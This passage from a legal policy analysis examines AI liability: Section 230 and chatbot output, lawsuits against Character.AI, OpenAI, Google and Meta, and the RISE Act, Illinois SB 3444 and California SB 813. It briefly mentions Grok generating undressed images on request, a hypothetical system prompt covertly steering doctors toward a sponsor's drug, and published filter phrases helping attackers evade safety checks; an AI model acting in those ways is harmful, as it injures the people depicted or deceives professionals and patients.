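Henderson and colleagues argue that courts should not give one answer for all generative AI. Immunity for all output would ignore that models often produce new content. But if Section 230 covered none of it, even careful companies would face some liability, because no safeguard works every time, and some companies might withdraw useful products. Henderson and colleagues also worry that courts could extend a blanket denial to search engines and other services that depend on Section 230. In their view, the justices "flinched" in *Gonzalez* when they saw how much a rule against ranking algorithms would affect.

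But judging each design separately could discourage companies from making their tools safer. A company whose tool quotes posts encouraging suicide might be immune. If it trains the model to write its own, safer answers, it becomes more like an author and may lose its immunity for any answers that are still harmful. Paying contractors to write example answers for training increases that risk, because the company is then supplying content itself. Ratings from ordinary users are legally safer but easier to manipulate, as Microsoft learned when users taught its Tay chatbot to produce racist messages. Copyright law creates the opposite incentive, because a company's fair use defense gets weaker the more closely its tool copies its sources.

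Congress passed Section 230 partly to stop courts from punishing services for moderating, as one had punished Prodigy. Henderson and colleagues would therefore read subsection (c)(2), which protects good-faith takedowns, as also protecting good-faith efforts to remove falsehoods from a model's output. They admit that a court might not extend that protection to text the company has created itself.

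They also propose their own conditional safe harbor. An AI company would be liable for false speech only if it had not used standard practices for reducing that risk when designing its system. Those practices might include human feedback in training, a way to correct persistent errors, and limits or warnings on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. A search engine that claims to report what is on the internet would not use a purely generative tool. A plaintiff would no longer have to prove what the company knew or intended.

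A company whose chatbot writes its own answers has little immunity to lose by making them safer, but a search engine or social network that adds AI has much more. Crowell & Moring advise platforms that want to keep the defense to avoid prompts and default settings that steer a tool's output based on its content. But a company has to steer output this way to make its chatbot refuse to encourage suicide. A best-practices law for AI would need a rule that following the practices cannot count against a company's immunity.

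### The lawsuits so far

In the best-known chatbot cases, the companies have mostly relied on defenses other than Section 230. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, after her teenage son killed himself in February 2024. The companies argued, among other things, that the chatbots' output was protected speech, but a federal judge in Florida let the suit continue in May 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025). The judge found it plausible that the companies owed a duty of care because the risks of humanlike chatbots were foreseeable, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI did not claim Section 230 as a defense, and took this as a sign that companies doubt it would work.

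OpenAI has made similar choices in a suit by the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the company has also relied on the First Amendment. Law360's summaries do not mention Section 230.

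The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google, saying its AI generated false accusations about him. Google's reported arguments were also ordinary defamation defenses. It said he had not shown that anyone saw or believed the statements, or that it acted with the "actual malice" a public figure must prove. A Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), on July 24. She left several novel questions for later, according to Claims Journal (2026).

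Another suit against Google closely resembles the example of the altered summary. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, says that customers canceled contracts after Google told them Wolf River had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general. The state had never sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In the main ruling so far, in January 2026, a court found that Google had moved the case to federal court too late, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

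Companies may be avoiding a Section 230 defense because they think it is weak. It is also hard to combine with a free speech defense, since a company that calls the output its own speech can hardly say that someone else provided it. The Third Circuit used similar reasoning in 2024 when it denied TikTok immunity after the app's algorithm showed a child a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge". The court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech. Other courts have granted immunity for recommendations.

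Meta invoked Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta*, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case on that ground in March 2026. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. One ad appeared to feature the television investor Kevin O'Leary, according to Tushnet's blog post *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the false text and images. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' ideas, but he wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta".

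On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a nearly identical suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. He reasoned that the scammers alone had written those ads and that Meta had only supplied neutral tools for distributing them. In *Bouck*, he emphasized that Meta had allegedly generated some of the false statements. Eric Goldman's post on the two cases, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), says one could read *Bouck* more broadly, as denying immunity whenever a model outputs something new. That reading goes too far if it covers a faithful summary of someone else's false claim.

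The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, when Seeborg held that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the plaintiffs from bringing it under state law. Another judge applied his reasoning to two similar cases in July. As Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress, the March ruling also assumed that the allegations were true and made no findings about what the tool had done. *Bouck* is therefore evidence of how judges may apply the test, but far from a settled rule.

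Companies have done better when they used AI to moderate users' content. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same federal district court ruled that X kept its Section 230 protection despite using AI this way.

### The bill to rule it out

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have settled the question by removing immunity from civil claims and criminal charges when the underlying conduct involved a service's use or provision of generative AI. Companies would have kept their protection for good-faith takedowns.

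The bill went further than denying immunity for a chatbot's own words. If a social network used AI to translate a user's libelous post accurately, the network might have lost its immunity because it used generative AI, even though the libel came from the user. Henderson and colleagues observe that introducing such a bill suggests AI companies might otherwise have some protection. That is weak evidence, because legislators often write bills to remove doubt.

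The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Hawley has since supported broader measures, including a bill that would make AI developers liable under product liability law. The bills to end Section 230 would make the question moot.

### Taking immunity away or handing it out

Offering immunity in return for best practices would have opposite effects on victims of hosted content and victims of generated content. Suppose a stranger posts on a social network that a dentist is a convicted fraudster, and the network ignores her reports. Today she can't sue the network for defamation. If Congress made immunity from defamation claims conditional, she could sue when the network failed to follow the best practices.

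Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a woman was convicted of a crime. She can probably sue the developer today, although she might not win. A safe harbor would remove that claim if the developer had followed the best practices. Victims as a group would be better off only if the practices prevented enough harm to make up for the lost claims.

The difference also affects Congress's leverage. A threat to withdraw Section 230 would worry a social network but not a company that only sells chatbot subscriptions. To influence that company, Congress would have to impose duties directly or offer new protection, as the RISE Act would in return for disclosure. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) suggests adjusting shields like Section 230 to make generative AI companies reduce harmful content. This would work only for the parts of their business the shield covers.

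Congress could also create new immunity by accident. If a law let AI services "keep" their Section 230 protection by following best practices, companies would argue that Congress believed they already had it. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that it does not extend Section 230 to generated output.

Most large AI companies both host other people's content and generate content with their own models. The last column of the table shows how the duties proposed for platforms, such as taking reports and removing unlawful images, would apply to each activity.

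| Part of the business | Section 230 today | What platform-style best practices would demand |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own posts and comments | Usually covered | A reporting form, prompt review, removal of unlawful images, basic logs |
| Hosting other developers' models | Probably covered for the host, less so for the developer | A way to report models built for abuse, and bans on repeat offenders |
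| Search links and exact quotations | Usually covered | A process for reports, and checks that a quotation keeps its meaning |
| Ranking and recommendations | Courts disagree | Checks that the system does not promote material already found unlawful |
| AI moderation of users' posts | Covered in *Ryan* | Records of decisions, and human review of disputed ones |
| Summaries of web pages | Contested | Comparison with the sources, and correction of repeated errors |
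| Chatbot answers, generated images and ad copy | Probably not covered | Filters and testing, since there is often nothing to remove |
| Actions by agents | Not covered if the claim is about conduct | Little that fits; limits on what the agent can do would help more |

Section 230 might not protect developers of models that people download and run offline on their own computers, because it protects an "interactive computer service", which has to give multiple users access to a server. Henderson and colleagues think a developer could easily get around this, for example by having the software check the time on a server.

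Notice and takedown works much better for hosted posts than for chatbot answers. If the dentist reports a false answer, the company can delete that conversation, but the model may generate the same claim for the next person who asks. The company could block all answers about her, but that would also hide true information and might affect other people with her name. Henderson and colleagues warn that strict liability rules could lead companies to build systems that say only positive things about people, or nothing at all.

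Grok's images on X show why a company might need both kinds of practice. In a proposed class action in San José, a woman says she posted a clothed photo of herself on X in January 2026 and found the next day that Grok had generated an image of her from it and publicly posted that image. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs say users had been giving Grok instructions such as "Remove her clothes". A duty to delete reported images would have helped her only after other people could see the picture. To prevent the image from being made, xAI would have had to make Grok refuse the request.

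## What would AI developers have to disclose in return for immunity?

AI developers probably have little Section 230 immunity to lose for what their models write, so two recent bills offered them new protection instead. The RISE Act, a federal bill from June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over mistakes their products make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, from February 2026, would have protected the largest developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. Under both bills, developers qualify for protection mainly by publishing documents, and neither bill sets a minimum level of safety.

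### Whom the RISE Act would protect

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill. In her office's press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. Under the bill, professionals would keep their legal duty to check the AI's output, and developers would have to publish the information professionals need to check it.

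U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) defines a developer broadly, as anyone who trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or sells it under their own brand, even if another company built the underlying technology. If a start-up builds a diagnostic tool on a large lab's model, both companies are probably developers. A hospital that retrains the tool on its own scans may be one too.

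A "learned professional" has specialized training and a government license or certification, owes clients a duty of care, and exercises independent judgment when using tools such as AI. Lummis's examples are physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisors. Most programmers and journalists would not count, because they have no license. If a doctor gives a patient the wrong dose because of a chatbot's answer, the developer may be immune, but the bill gives it no immunity if the patient gets the same answer directly from the chatbot.

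The part about independent judgment could force a developer to defend a doctor's work in order to keep its own immunity. If the doctor approved every recommendation without reading it, a patient could argue that no learned professional had used the product.

The immunity covers "errors", including false, misleading or fabricated output, harmful omissions, and failure to do something the product is expressly or implicitly claimed to be able to do. The definition refers to harm that "a reasonable developer could foresee", which is also much of what a plaintiff has to show in a negligence case. So the bill would protect a developer that was careless, but not one that was reckless or committed willful misconduct.

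A developer that qualified would be "immune from civil liability". The phrase doesn't mention immunity from suit, so under the reasoning of the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, courts would probably treat it as a defense that a developer might have to litigate to the end. A judge can easily check whether a document was on a website by a certain date, but a plaintiff who plausibly alleges recklessness will probably get discovery.

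The bill would preempt state law, so a state could not let patients sue over a protected error. It would still allow claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation, and claims over uses outside professional work.

### Model cards, system prompts and instructions to raters

The developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing a product, and maintain both afterward. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, how it fails, and the work it is suited for.

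A model card is a public technical document that, under the bill, must describe where the training data came from, how the developer tested the product, how well it performed, what it is for, its limits, and the safeguards against errors. The card must also be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". This requirement could improve the cards, since one company's thorough card would raise the minimum for its rivals. But a company could never be sure that its own card was good enough, because a rival might later publish a better one. The requirement would also allow thin cards if every company published them.

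The model specification is the set of instructions that establish how the product should behave. It includes:

- the system prompt, which is text the developer gives the model before a user's first question, along with any other text or images that the user can't see;
- any "constitution" or similar guide that the developer used in training, including when one AI system trains another;
- the instructions and scoring guides for people who rate the model's answers, if the developer trains the model on their ratings.

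These instructions can affect a professional's work without the professional knowing. A medical chatbot's system prompt might tell it to recommend a sponsor's drug whenever two drugs seem equally suitable, and the doctor would see only the recommendation. Less obviously, instructions that tell raters to reward confident answers may teach the model not to express uncertainty.

The bill does not require developers to publish the model or its training data. A radiologist deciding whether to trust a tool would learn more from the test results in the model card than from the specification, because published instructions don't show how reliably the model follows them.

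A start-up that builds on another company's model can't publish a constitution or rating guide it has never seen, and the bill makes no exception for this. If the lab that trained the model keeps those documents secret, the start-up probably can't qualify for immunity. VentureBeat (2025) told engineers that they should expect to check, before a system goes live, that every supplier has published its documents. Start-ups would therefore have a reason to prefer labs that publish, and a lab might worry more about losing those customers than about the occasional malpractice suit.

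Developers could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product, and would have to justify each redaction in writing when they made it. The bill assigns no agency to review these justifications, so in practice a court would review them only after someone sued.

The safety rule would stop a company from hiding a dangerous instruction by calling it a trade secret, but it could also force companies to publish information that helps attackers. For example, a system prompt might list phrases people use when seeking instructions for making nerve agents. Because the list relates to safety, the developer could not redact it, and anyone who wanted the instructions would know which phrases to avoid. VentureBeat similarly worried that published prompts and known failures would give attackers "a richer target map". Congress could let developers withhold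 such passages from the public if they disclosed them to an agency in confidence.

### A failure found on day 0 and published on day 45

A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a "new and material failure mode". A developer that missed the deadline would lose the immunity only if the failure to update proximately caused a harm after the deadline. A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.

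Suppose a hospital's radiologists use an AI model to find bleeding in brain scans. The developer published everything required before release. On day 0 its engineers discover that the model misses some small bleeds in scans from one brand of scanner. The developer has to publish this by day 30 but doesn't do so until day 45. On day 20 the model and a radiologist both miss a bleed in one patient, and on day 40 the same thing happens to another. Both patients suffer brain damage.

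| Whom the patient sues | Patient harmed on day 20 | Patient harmed on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Immune, unless its conduct was reckless or willful | Not immune, if missing the day 30 deadline caused the harm |
| The radiologist | The patient can sue, but must prove malpractice | Same |
| The hospital | The patient can sue over the radiologist's malpractice or the hospital's own carelessness | Same |

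The first patient would have difficulty suing the developer because it still had ten days left before the deadline. She could argue that it was reckless to know about missed brain bleeds for 20 days and say nothing. That argument would be strong if the engineers had confirmed the problem and simply waited for the deadline, but weak if they were still working out what was wrong. Without proof of recklessness, she can sue only the radiologist and the hospital, and they may have done nothing wrong. Perhaps most competent radiologists would have missed the bleed, and nobody had warned the radiologist or the hospital about the scanner. She would then get nothing. Under ordinary state law, she could at least argue that the developer should have warned the hospital sooner.

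She could also argue that the 30-day period applies only to the public documents, and not to the separate documentation the bill requires for professionals, which must describe "known" failure modes. On that reading, the developer had already failed a condition by day 20. A court might well reject this argument because it would make the 30 days almost pointless, but the text doesn't rule it out.

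The second patient has a better case, but she must show that an update by day 30 would have made a difference. She probably can if the hospital reads such notices at once and would have had a second radiologist check scans from that brand. If the hospital usually takes a month to act on a notice, the developer can argue that a timely update would not have helped her, and it may keep its immunity because its customer was slow. Even if the developer loses its immunity, she still has to prove negligence or another ordinary claim.

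A developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only if the delay is shown to have caused harm, a condition VentureBeat left out of its account. But the developer then loses immunity "relating to an artificial intelligence product", and the bill doesn't clearly limit this to the injured person's own claim. The first patient could argue that the second patient's injury ended the developer's immunity for the whole product. It would be more sensible to decide each claim separately, and Congress could say so in a few words.

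If the hospital compensated the first patient, it would normally try to recover part of the money from the developer. The bill would probably prevent this too, because it preempts "any claim arising under State law" over a protected error, whoever brings it. It is unclear whether the hospital could still enforce a contract in which the developer promised to cover such losses.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, said his team had advised Lummis's office and tentatively endorsed the bill. According to VentureBeat, he worried that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, that companies might redact too much, and that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret.

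The hospital example supports his concern about the delay, because a developer could learn of a dangerous fault and lawfully leave it out of its public documents for a month. Thirty days might be reasonable for rewriting a full model card, but a short warning takes much less time. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

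A voluntary bargain lets companies opt out, which makes it harder to object that the government is compelling them to speak. Companies that sell mainly to consumers would lose the least by opting out, because the bill would not protect them from most of their customers' lawsuits.

The bill has made no progress. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the introduction. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025). It was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

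### Illinois's shield for catastrophes

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have applied to developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It would probably have covered all the biggest American AI companies.

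The bill would have protected these developers only from liability for "critical harms", meaning those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

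News coverage sometimes left out part of this definition. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) listed the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but the bill also required the deaths, injuries or damage. This meant a developer could have had more protection after a larger attack. If terrorists used a model to make a chemical weapon and seriously injured 300 people, the bill could have protected the developer, but if they injured 99, the victims could have sued the developer for ordinary negligence.

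The second route also had an odd boundary. Its shield would have covered the developer of an AI agent that shut down a power grid on its own and caused $2 billion in damage, but if a human hacker had directed the same model to do it, the developer could have faced ordinary claims.

To be protected, a developer could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety and security protocol on its website, along with a transparency report for each new model. The protocol had to summarize how the developer tests for critical harms, what level of risk would make it act, and what precautions it takes and how it judges them. It also had to summarize whether and how the developer uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, how it monitors models after release, and how it decides that a new model needs more testing. The transparency report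 had to name the model, summarize the test results, and describe what the developer had done about any risks it found.

The developer would have chosen its own tests and risk levels. It could have met the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it used none. It had to follow its protocol before releasing the model, but under the text, immunity did not depend on following it afterward. A developer could therefore have promised to monitor for misuse, stopped a week after release, and kept its immunity unless a court found this reckless. Cox ignored its own policy in much the same way and lost its copyright safe harbor as a result.

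Developers could have made "appropriate" redactions to protect security, trade secrets or other proprietary information, without giving reasons. They could have withheld a list of nerve-agent phrases, but also nearly anything they considered commercially sensitive.

Some developers would not have needed to publish anything new. The bill waived both documents if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also have earned the protection by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements that the European Union adopts under Article 56 of its AI Act. Or it could have signed an agreement with a federal agency to give the agency access to its models, help evaluate them, and let the government release information about models already on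 the market. A developer that chose the federal route would have had to certify to the Illinois attorney general that its agreement qualified. A false certification would have violated the act, but the bill set no penalty for one.

OpenAI had asked California for something similar. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the governor that developers who complied with federal and international frameworks should have a safe harbor from the state's own rules, according to nomadsvagabonds in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. SB 3444 used the same outside commitments to protect companies from lawsuits rather than from regulation.

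### Who supported the bill

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for federal rules. A spokesperson said OpenAI supports approaches like this because they focus on "what matters most", which he described as reducing the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

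Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's relations with state governments, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and said that transparency laws should make AI companies accountable (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Fernandez exaggerated, since the bill covered only critical harms and left developers liable for recklessness. But most lawsuits over a catastrophe would probably allege negligence, and a developer that had published its documents could have defeated those suits.

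The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported a competing bill, objected to the bargain itself. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, said there was "no reason existing AI companies should be facing reduced liability". Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes him as saying that 90 percent of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the question did not mention that the companies would have to do anything in return, so the poll provides little evidence about support for conditional immunity.

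Two law professors thought the conditions were too weak. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University described the exchange as "a very weak requirement" for "near total protection" from claims over extreme events. Weil had worked on bills in other states that would increase developers' liability.

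Even the sponsor, Cunningham, wrote in April that it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief", according to PPC Land (2026).

In May OpenAI changed its position. In written testimony obtained by Transformer and reported in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help to harmonize safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for an endorsement. That explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's main provision, the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", and the company's spokesperson had praised the bill's approach without any reservation about liability.

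OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the competing bill, SB 315, which requires safety plans and outside audits without offering immunity, and which became law in July. SB 3444 never got a committee vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, its last deadline, and BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action in July. SB 3444 is effectively dead, since its sponsor doubted its central provision and its best-known supporter has disavowed it.

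### How much of this developers already publish

SB 3444 would have gotten companies to do very little that they were not already doing. California's SB 53, which had been in force for a month when Cunningham introduced SB 3444, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report on the risks of new models. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is unrelated to Lummis's RISE Act. According to the law firm Akerman, both states require developers to write plans for catastrophic risks and update them every year. The law Illinois passed instead follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

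SB 3444 also treated a developer as compliant if it followed another state's "substantially similar" framework. A company that obeyed California's law could therefore have asked for immunity in Illinois without writing anything new. Qualifying through EU rules would have been nearly as easy for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. The EU's threshold for its strictest rules is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure, so any model that qualified for the Illinois shield on computing power also met the EU threshold.

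The federal route would not have demanded much more. By May 2026, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had signed agreements for federal testing before release, according to Transformer. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary evaluation program. A federal testing agreement would have qualified only if it let the government release information about its evaluations of public models.

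The best argument for SB 3444 is that it might have made companies take their existing duties more seriously. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only the state attorneys general can enforce the three state laws and that victims cannot sue under them. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation. The risk of losing protection against billions of dollars in claims would have given a developer a much stronger reason to follow its protocol, at least until release. But without SB 3444, the developer would face those claims anyway, and a plaintiff could use a broken protocol as evidence of negligence.

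The RISE Act asks for more that is new.

| Disclosure | RISE Act | SB 3444 | What large developers do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for catastrophic risks | Not required | Required | California requires it |
| Risks and test results for a new model | Required | Summary required | California requires a summary; most companies voluntarily publish more |
| Sources of training data | Required | Not required | EU law requires a public summary |
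| Constitution or similar guide | Required | Not required | OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs |
| System prompt | Required | Not required | Anthropic and xAI have published some of theirs |
| Instructions to human raters | Required | Not required | Companies rarely publish them |
| Material failures found after release | Required within 30 days | Not required | State laws cover only the most serious incidents |

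For a large lab, most of the new disclosures would be system prompts, instructions to raters and timely updates about failures. The updates would be the most useful to a doctor or lawyer and the easiest for the lab to publish. Outside researchers would probably get more from the rating instructions, which could help them explain why a model flatters users or sounds overconfident.

The bill would require more of smaller companies that sell specialized tools. The state laws apply only to frontier developers, so a start-up with a radiology or legal research product may publish little beyond its marketing. To earn immunity, it would have to publish a model card with test results that a hospital could compare with a competitor's.

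The start-up would also have to publish its system prompt, which for some of these companies is much of what they have added to another company's model. A rival could copy it in an afternoon. The start-up could call the prompt a trade secret, but it could redact only passages unrelated to safety, and nearly every instruction in a medical tool affects safety. Some start-ups would therefore keep the prompt secret and buy insurance instead of seeking immunity.

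## What would certification by an outside body require, and what would it earn?

Under both the RISE Act and SB 3444, a developer could earn protection with documents that nobody checks until someone sues. Several states have considered a stricter arrangement, in which a private body inspects an AI system and the developer's protection depends on the result. In 2025 a California bill offered developers almost complete protection from injury claims on these terms. The version that became law in September 2026 sets up the inspectors but gives developers no immunity for using them.

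### Licensing the inspectors

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a bill from the 2025–26 session, sets out the fullest version of the model. A private organization applies to the attorney general for a license as an independent verification organization (IVO). Its application must name the risks it will check for, define an acceptable level of each, and explain how it will measure them. The attorney general licenses the organization only for the risks its plan handles adequately.

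A developer that wants verification, which is voluntary, then gives an IVO access to its risk reports and its plans for governing the system. The IVO can order fixes, and it must withdraw its verification if the developer doesn't make them or stops cooperating. If the system later injures someone, the developer can use the verification in court.

The government judges a few inspectors instead of every model, so it needs fewer people who can test models. The inspectors can also change their tests as the technology changes. An Ohio IVO could put new requirements into effect as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject them. That is far quicker than amending a statute, but an IVO could also weaken a test and use the weaker version until the attorney general rejected it.

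The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Governments would license competing private regulators and require AI companies to buy services from one of them. In April 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which companies that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The state bills also protected developers from claims over their own mistakes.

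Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model in several states, sponsored California's bill. It says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from AI labs. But it isn't neutral, since it told California legislators that it was one of the few organizations qualified to become a verifier.

Fathom compares IVOs to the board that writes American accounting standards and to LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. Both examples show that private bodies can write standards that whole industries use. But a tenant injured by a falling ceiling can still sue, even if the building has a LEED certificate.

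### California's certification shield

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, as the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. In March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, replaced the whole text. Under the new version, the attorney general would designate verifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), for three years at a time.

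According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have required a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) to verify that the developer used "heightened care" and followed best practices before and after release. The developer would have had to report incidents and newly detected risks to the MRO, protect whistleblowers, and renew the certificate after large enough updates. Each MRO would also have needed an approach to severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act autonomously.

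In return, anyone sued for personal injury or property damage would have had an affirmative defense if the AI system was certified at the time of the injury. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

The certificate alone would have proved most of this defense, so even a careless defendant might have won before discovery.

The committee's staff illustrated this with a self-driving car company that notices serious safety problems in a certified AI application and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The company knew about the danger but didn't intend the death, so the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The MRO might lose its designation, but that wouldn't compensate the family.

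The staff also objected to the limits on the attorney general, who had to designate at least one MRO and could not modify an applicant's plan. Each MRO would have audited its own independence from the industry. The staff worried that competing MROs would lower their standards to win clients, and that developers would do only enough to keep their certificates.

The bill's academic supporters replied that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate it well. That is a good reason to use outside experts, but it doesn't explain why a developer that hires them should be immune from negligence claims. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company could already show a jury that it had followed good independent standards. They argued that a victim shouldn't lose her case because the standards were bad.

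### A presumption that did very little

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used due care. Only developers could use the presumption, so the car company in the staff's example would have lost its protection. The committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025.

The amendment weakened the protection more than the word "presumption" suggests. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and anyone who sues for negligence already has to present evidence of carelessness to win. Expert testimony that a careful developer would have run another test might have been enough. The March defense also covered product liability claims that don't require carelessness, and a presumption of due care is little help against those.

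Even this version stalled when the California Senate Committee on Appropriations held the bill on May 23, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) had warned of costs to the Justice Department and the courts.

McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason for the change, and its section on costs still describes the presumption, apparently in text left over from 2025. That section also says the presumption might encourage more people to sue, which is odd because it would have made their cases slightly harder to win.

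Politics probably explains the change. The shield had turned trial lawyers and consumer groups against the bill without winning over the industry it protected. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represent technology and other businesses, opposed the bill even when it offered near-total protection. The Chamber called its terms vague, and both groups objected that MROs would exclude industry. Dropping the protection therefore lost McNerney little business support. By July 2026, the trial lawyers and children's advocates were no longer among the registered opponents, and several AI safety groups had joined the supporters.

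### What the 2026 law gives a developer

The bill changed twice more before it passed. The June version would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one minimum and one more demanding. IVOs would have checked systems against the more demanding set, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transportation and every other field. The final version has no commission and no standards for AI systems, only criteria for choosing IVOs.

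Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has the full text. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements for IVOs, criteria for choosing them and procedures for removing them. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the companies it inspects a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

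Neither the affirmative defense nor the presumption made it into the law. One sentence of the law addresses lawsuits by people harmed by an AI system. It makes an audit of the system under a standard identified through the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Assembly committee proposed a version of that sentence in July. The provision lets a developer tell the jury about the audit, which the trial lawyers said companies could already do. The law also provides that failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

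The sentence about audits covers unfavorable audits as well as favorable ones. If an auditor warned that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and the company released it anyway, the victim's lawyer would want the jury to know. A company that expects a bad report therefore has a reason not to commission an audit.

It is also unclear which audits count. The June draft would have had a commission write the standards, but the final law only tells the agency to consult working groups on "the identification of standards". If the agency never clearly identifies them, the sentence about audits may not apply to any audit.

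California's SB 813 doesn't require anyone to undergo an evaluation, though the Office of Senator McNerney said it establishes independent evaluations of AI. Its main use may be to create a list of trustworthy auditors that a later law could require developers to hire. The office also called SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation, but Connecticut had authorized IVOs four months earlier.

### The same idea in four other states

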